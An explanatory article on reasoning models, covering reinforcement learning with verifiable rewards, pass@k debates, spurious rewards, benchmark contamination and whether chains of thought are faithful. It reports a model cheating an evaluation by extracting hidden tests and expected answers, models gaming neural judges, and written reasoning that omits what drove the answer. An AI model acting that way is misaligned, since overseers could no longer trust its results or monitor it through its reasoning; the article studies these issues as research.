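# Reasoning models: how well they reason, transfer between fields and work alone for hours

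## What is a reasoning model, and what is claimed for it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The first of the current line was o1, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Developers now sell these models for mathematics, programming, science, law and finance, and make three claims: that the models reason step by step, that what they learn in mathematics and code carries over to other fields, and that they can work unattended on software for hours or days. Each claim has a modest version and an ambitious one, and people often cite evidence for the modest version as if it supported the ambitious one.

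### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats, sometimes many thousands of times, until the model outputs a marker that ends the reply.

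The model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer in the very next token, it can't do more work on a hard question than on an easy one. But whatever it has already written becomes part of its input. For example, a model that first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" can work out 17 × 24 by adding two numbers already in its input, instead of having to produce 408 in one step.

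Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), they first got models to write one just by putting a few worked examples, including the steps, in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). The models then wrote their own steps and did better on mathematics and logic. Researchers later found that a prompt without any examples could have the same effect.

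An ordinary chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024, is trained to follow instructions and answers almost immediately. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) contrasts its short replies, of fairly constant length, with those of o1 and of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose chains of thought vary in length with the problem. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which developers call "thinking", and then the answer for the user. In DeepSeek-R1 and several others, a special token separates the two, as *AlphaOne* (2025) explains. Developers produce this behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

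OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests. On AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the questions and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. (An appendix to the post gives 9.3% for GPT-4o.) On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in chemistry, physics and biology, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%, again with one attempt at each question. o1's score was higher than that of the PhD-holding experts whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison, though OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects. OpenAI also reported that human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks.

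Other developers followed quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in 2025 that developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, so "reasoning model" no longer describes a separate kind of product. Users of Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, cannot switch off its thinking, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that month, has a setting for how much thinking it does. OpenAI's published comparison of the two models ran Astra at "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

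### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses again. For instance, an agent fixing a bug opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, and changes the line again if they fail.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Results depend on both the model and the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new model and an updated Codex together finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, so the speedup can't be attributed to the model alone.

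The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens. According to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*, that is enough for an entire codebase in a single run. A long run can still exceed the window, and then the harness has to drop or summarise the earlier part.

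A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as the AIME questions, which each have one correct number as the answer. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the final answer is chosen. On AIME, o1 got 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring function picked from 1,000.

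Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If that data includes a forum page with the solutions to last year's exam, the model may answer a question on that exam correctly by recalling the solution.

### The three claims, weak and strong

| Claim | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Writing out steps raises the share of correct answers. | The written steps are the computation that yields the answer, and the same procedure works on reworded and longer problems. |
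| Transfer | Training on mathematics and code brings some gain on some other tasks. | That training builds a general skill, which also serves in fields where no program can check the answer. |
| Unattended work | An agent can finish some well-specified software tasks that take a person hours. | People can hand an agent a real project of hours or days and rely on what comes back. |

One form of the reasoning claim can be true without the other, because a model's answers could become more accurate even if its written reasoning doesn't show how it reached them. The model could take the answer from a hint in the question and then write a plausible derivation that ends there. Or the extra tokens could help because they allow more computation, whatever words they contain. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1 through its chain of thought, but only "assuming it is faithful and legible". *Reasoning Promotes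 Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* cites evidence that models only sometimes include their true reasoning in the thinking part. That is acceptable to someone who only wants the right answer, but not to someone who wants to audit the model by reading its steps.

People often mistake a model's breadth for proof of transfer between fields. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as the state of the art in computer use, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the successor as "a new standard for professional work". Even if these claims are correct, they do not show that practice in mathematics made the model better at law, because OpenAI may have trained it on legal work as well. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI did train GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. Evidence of transfer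 would be a model that practised in one field and improved in another. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) provides evidence against a strong claim of transfer, having found that models with thinking training only in checkable fields do not generalise well to ordinary chat. More than a year later, the question was still open. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far progress on automatically checkable work carries over to other work.

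Developers describe unattended runs of many hours, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable* states that Claude Fable 5, in a suitable harness, "can work for days at a time". That claim doesn't include a success rate. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, one of its researchers points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify. Succeeding half the time on eight-hour tasks is remarkable for a program, but it doesn't mean that a manager can delegate eight-hour tasks to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that people still write their own e-mails, even though most e-mails take less than an hour to write and models have been passing hour-long tests for some time.

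### Running time, human task time and number of steps

Reports about long autonomous work mix up three quantities. Running time is the clock time the model spends working. Human task time is how long a skilled person needs for the same job. The number of steps is usually the number of actions for an agent, such as commands, edits and searches, and the number of inferences in the chain of thought for a single answer.

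Suppose one model takes 20 minutes and 40 actions to do a programming job that takes a person eight hours. Another runs for a day and takes 3,000 actions on a job that takes a person one hour. Measured by how long a person would need, the first model did eight times as much work in a seventy-second of the time. A headline about how long AI can work alone would still feature the second model, even though it may have run that long only because it was stuck.

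The best-known measure in this area is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR expects a model to succeed at a given rate, often 50%. METR says explicitly in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the figure does not measure how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, and they often write the code in one go where a person would go back and forth. So human task time doesn't determine how many steps an agent takes either.

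METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

Developers' own numbers need the same care, because some measure how long a task would take a person and others measure how long agents run. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and each OpenAI researcher now gets 5.7 "agent workdays" out of them per day. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous operation, and a researcher can get 45 hours of it in one day by running several agents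 at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that 1,000 agents shared the job, so the total was up to 30,000 hours of agent time, but how long the task would take a person is unknown.

A long running time is, if anything, a drawback. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

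### Controlled tests, and why a high score is not enough

A controlled test changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, so that any difference in score can be attributed to that factor. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o is not a controlled test, because the two models differ in their training as well as in the steps they write. Nobody can tell how much of the 62-point gap on AIME comes from the steps. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rises when it spends more time thinking, which is closer to a controlled test because the model stays the same. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compared training with long chains of thought on everyday requests with standard training on human preferences, and found gains of 3 to 7 points on chat benchmarks and 1 to 3 points on other tasks such as creative writing.

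All of this bears only on the weak forms of the claims. The strong forms need more intrusive tests, in which the tester alters a written step in the model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes too, swaps the names and numbers in a problem, or trains a model on mathematics alone and tests it in another subject.

A benchmark score cannot replace such tests, because a model can reach the same score in different ways, including contamination and cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. In some tasks, the model's submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in one task the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it treated those runs.

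Benchmark results also depend on the choice of tasks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. The METR note adds that developers can train models on anything a program can mark, so a test-maker who wants to avoid overstating the models' abilities has to build more realistic tasks than the developers do. A model that does well on hard tasks may still fail easy ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that some models excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects.

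Controlled tests are hardest to run on the models people most want to know about. An outside researcher cannot compare Claude Fable 5.2 with and without its thinking, since the thinking is always on. When OpenAI launched o1, it decided to show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. METR got access to the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Researchers have therefore done most of the controlled work on small or older models, and readers usually have to infer whether a given result holds for the models of late 2026.

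## What does reinforcement learning add to the underlying model?

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning. Base models can already solve some competition problems if they get enough attempts. So when a model scores higher after reinforcement learning, it may be able to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve at all, or it may just be more reliable on problems the base model solved occasionally. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which is happening.

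### One step of training

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One step goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the answers differ.
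2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

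Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight attempts is correct, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct answer when seven are correct. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail 16 attempts in a row about 85% of the time.

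All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a correct answer that contains a mistaken step reinforces the mistake too.

GRPO also limits how much training can change the model. It uses a method called clipping, which compares each token's new probability with its probability before the update. Once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores further pushes in the same direction. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

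### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the best-known open demonstration. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Training rewarded the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

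During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the trained model's accuracy to 86.7%. With either method, it scored higher than the average human participant.

The answers also became steadily longer, although the reward was not based on length. The model came to write hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, going back over earlier steps and trying alternatives. At one point in training, its use of "wait" in these passages rose suddenly. Some of the growth in length came from a higher limit. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped immediately.

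R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the released DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning that included general requests. R1-Zero is the better experiment because it compares one model before and after one kind of training. The comparison leaves little doubt that RLVR can greatly increase the share of correct answers in mathematics. But a 15.6% success rate on the first attempt doesn't show how many problems the base model could have solved in a hundred attempts.

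### Counting what a model can solve at all

The usual measure for that is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers collect a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k from the n would include a correct one:

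pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If two of eight attempts are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over all the problems.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k when k is larger. Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Model B has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 80% of the problems and no chance on the others, so its pass@k is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7^k).

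| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 53% |
| 4 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |

Someone who needs the right answer the first time should use A, even though B can solve more of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with RLVR resemble A and their base models resemble B. It compares the two on mathematics, code and visual problems, mainly using Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

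On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 questions at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

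The first 150 steps more than doubled ordinary accuracy (pass@1) and barely changed pass@256. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms, which scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256, in some cases slightly above the base model. Pass@256 fell clearly only later in training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Going by the reported batch size, the model had by then gone through the same 2,000 problems nearly 30 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. The fall in pass@256 may therefore be largely due to training too long on a small set of problems, rather than to a general limit of reinforcement learning.

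RLVR could still plausibly be limited to what the base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, and this happens with problems at the edge of the model's ability. As the model concentrates on approaches that usually work, it can also lose unusual ones that solved a few other problems. The paper argues that outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, can get the model past this limit.

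Learning from a stronger model does seem to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, a method called distillation. It solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts per problem they tried.

### Lucky answers and longer training

With hundreds of attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get the right one on about 64% of the questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes pass@k a poor measure of reasoning, and proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

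They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after RLVR. A smaller model judged each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up as before on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

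Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly, correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning gives it 20% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.41. Attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of about +1.0, and those with faulty reasoning get about −0.43, so training favours correct reasoning overall. The argument assumes that correct reasoning gives the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, which the researchers admit may not always be true. It also doesn't guarantee better reasoning on questions outside the training set. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still came from flawed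 reasoning.

Luck doesn't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same crossover on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. They also read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems (leaving out an unclear case), and the trained model for four of six. These findings are hard to reconcile with the gap that Wen and colleagues report, but the hand checks cover very few problems and a smaller model, while Wen and colleagues' result depends on an automatic judge and a single pair of models.

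Another reply is that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, ran reinforcement learning for much longer. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had stuck to one field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Their model showed new patterns of reasoning, though they also acknowledged a loss on pass@k. NVIDIA's later *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* maintains that ProRL could expand what a model can solve, but says that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and the model stagnated or got worse.

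Four of the ProRL researchers then worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, which counted the questions that gained their first verified solution after RLVR and those that lost all of theirs. Across the benchmarks as a whole, training brought some new problems within reach but put more out of reach, at least for the number of attempts allowed.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers run the test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that a limit on answer length can create a crossover or hide one, because base models tend to ramble and the limit cuts them off more often. Its comparison of two models with 1.5 billion parameters varied the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Under the paper's stricter statistical standard, a crossover is established only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind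 at some larger k, on the same problems.

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's flagships. Yue et al. and Wen et al. tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the 2026 work on answer length used much smaller ones. Outsiders can't run the comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base models it requires. DeepSeek's models are open, so a group with enough hardware could try it on R1-Zero.

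### Training on random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a base model can already do, the reward might not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with progressively worse rewards while keeping everything else the same. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

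| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

A researcher who tested a new reward on this model and saw a 20-point gain would probably have concluded that the reward worked. The same bad rewards did little for Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse.

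This may be partly because the training led Qwen2.5-Math to write Python code more often in its reasoning, which seems to help even though the model can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with any of the bad rewards, roughly 90% or more of its answers included code. Just prompting the model to reason in code also raised its score.

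But random rewards favour code no more than anything else, so the bias must have another source. In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping. For a token with a probability of 0.85, a band of 0.8 to 1.2 times that value runs from 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit has no effect, and clipping can only limit how far the token's probability falls. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping limits rises and falls equally. Over many random updates, the model therefore drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write.

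### Had the model seen the test?

Another possible explanation is contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions from May 2025, released after the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completion rate fell to zero.

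The AIME exams show the same contrast between old and new questions. Given 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 questions exactly and none of the 2025 questions. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other types of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

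Wu, Zhang and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorised, using a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. With correct rewards, the model also did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, which suggests that training did more than help it choose among answers it already produced. However, the pass@k studies allowed hundreds of attempts, which makes the untrained model harder to beat. The reward also gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, unlike the usual pass-or-fail reward.

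The same study found that Qwen's base model scores lower when the question is put in Qwen's official chat format, because it has never learned that format. Reinforcement learning teaches it the format, and much of the apparent gain only brings the score back to what the base model gets from the plain question. DeepSeek's figure of 15.6% for its base model could be too low for a similar reason, although a format problem could hardly account for a rise of 62 points.

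The evidence for contamination is strong for Qwen2.5 on the older benchmarks, but researchers disagree about whether it explains all the gains from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that the newer Qwen3-8B also improved when trained on incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo did not. It interpreted this as contamination, though it found weaker signs of memorised answers than in Qwen2.5-Math. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), lists a further view, that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards. Gains on some non-Qwen models support this view. The review considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

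### Results from a single model family

Much of the open research on RLVR has used Qwen models, often Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods on a wider range of models. One method trains a model on its own majority answers, and the other trains it on a single example problem. Both worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed to help the other model families. A gain that appears only on Qwen may therefore reflect what Qwen learned from the text used in its initial training, which may have included the test questions.

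This doesn't make every result on Qwen wrong, but a study of a new reward should at least include a run with random rewards to show how much of the gain has nothing to do with the reward. It should also use a second model family and problems newer than the models, and measure the base model with the prompt that suits it best.

The dispute over pass@k has the same weakness. Yue and colleagues included Llama, but most of their models were Qwen, as were both models that Wen and colleagues compared. If a base model has memorised part of MATH-500 or AIME 2024, some of its rare successes in hundreds of attempts may come from memory, which would make the base model look more capable than it is and the gain from training look smaller. That is a reason to give more weight to AIME 2025, where Wen and colleagues found an especially large gap in favour of the trained model.

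## Does the model use the steps it writes down?

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a model's accuracy can rise even if its written steps don't produce its answers. Researchers have tested whether models use these steps by editing the chain of thought, planting hints in the question, and making models answer without writing anything first.

### Why writing steps could help

A model's design limits how much it can compute per token. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers. Information passes up through the layers once for each token, and a result from the top layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down.

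Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the question lists 1,000 swaps. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap has to make one small update per token, while a model that answers immediately has to process all 1,000 swaps within its fixed number of layers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much intermediate tokens expand the range of problems a transformer can solve for inputs of any length. They let the number of these tokens grow with the length of the input, n.

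| Intermediate tokens | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not every process with a fixed number of states (the five cups are out of reach), and not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| In proportion to log n | 10 | Little more, and no concrete problem is known where this helps |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of states |
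| In proportion to n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route connects two points in the network |
| Any fixed power of n | varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To read the current place on the tape, the transformer looks back for the token from the machine's last write there. In this construction the written tokens are the computation, so a wrong token would spoil the steps that depend on it.

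None of this shows that a trained model works that way. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist for a slightly modified, idealised transformer, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. The negative results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a model with many layers may still manage ten or twenty swaps without writing down steps. Still, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought in the same limited class of problems.

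The extra steps don't have to be words, either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run their layers repeatedly without writing anything down. Such a model can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. So the theory explains why some problems need many steps in sequence, but it can't show whether the steps a model needs are the ones it writes.

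### Editing the chain of thought

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes. The answer depends only on the written step in stepwise reasoning, and only on the question in skip-step reasoning.

To tell the two apart, a tester has to make a written step inconsistent with the question. For 17 × 24, the tester could change "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 78" and let the model finish. A stepwise model would then answer 418, while a skip-step model would still answer 408.

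Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on Claude models of the time. They cut the chain short, inserted a mistake, reworded the chain, or replaced it with a row of dots, and then asked for the final answer. The models relied heavily on the chain in some tasks, most of all AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions), and mostly ignored it in others. How much a model relied on the chain was not strongly related to how much the chain improved its accuracy. The dots did not improve accuracy as the real steps did, so extra computation alone didn't seem to explain the improvement.

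Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which applied their tests to three families of open models, raises the possibility that larger models can solve more problems without the chain, so removing it doesn't change their answers. *Unreliable narrators*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, reports a pattern that fits this explanation. On hard benchmarks, cutting or corrupting the chain greatly reduced accuracy, and mistakes near the start did the most damage. On easy benchmarks, deleting the entire chain had little effect.

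An unchanged answer may also mean that the model noticed the planted mistake and ignored it. Models sometimes do this with their own mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes unedited chains in which a model makes an error and later corrects it without comment. In other unedited chains, models take clearly illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition.

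In *RFEval* (2026), a model's accuracy did not predict how faithful it was to its written reasoning. The test gave reasoning models a piece of reasoning that argued for a wrong answer, so a model that followed it would get the question wrong. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.31, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

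### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided the vagueness of ordinary language by training small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, explored it, and the path it found. The record lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to its list of candidates or finishes with it, so a program can check every line.

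They then shuffled the search records so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the record from an unrelated maze. A model trained on this data learns to write out an irrelevant search and then solve the maze it was given. They trained a third model on only the mazes and paths.

| Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
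| Correct search records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled search records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The shuffled records helped about as much as the correct ones, even though the model trained on them never wrote a record that was valid for its maze. When the researchers trained models on a second, looser type of maze, the model trained on shuffled records solved 89.1% of new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records.

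Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the records more accurate. Valmeekam and colleagues used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to raise the second of those scores from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of the model's correct paths that came with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on the first type of maze, that share stayed at about 98%.

The length of a record wasn't a dependable sign of effort either. On the type of maze the model had trained on, its records were longer for mazes that were harder for A* (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on the unfamiliar type there was almost no relationship (0.02).

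It isn't clear why irrelevant records help so much. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the records in a smaller dataset, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They suspect that consistency matters more than meaning. The checking program also accepts only valid A* steps, so the model's tokens could still carry useful information in some other form.

These are very small models that learned by imitating a rigid format, and a chain of thought in English could work differently. But the researchers got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. The experiment at least removes one common argument for faithfulness, that the model must be reaching its answer by the steps it writes because it scores higher with them.

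### Hints the model doesn't mention

In the hint test, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

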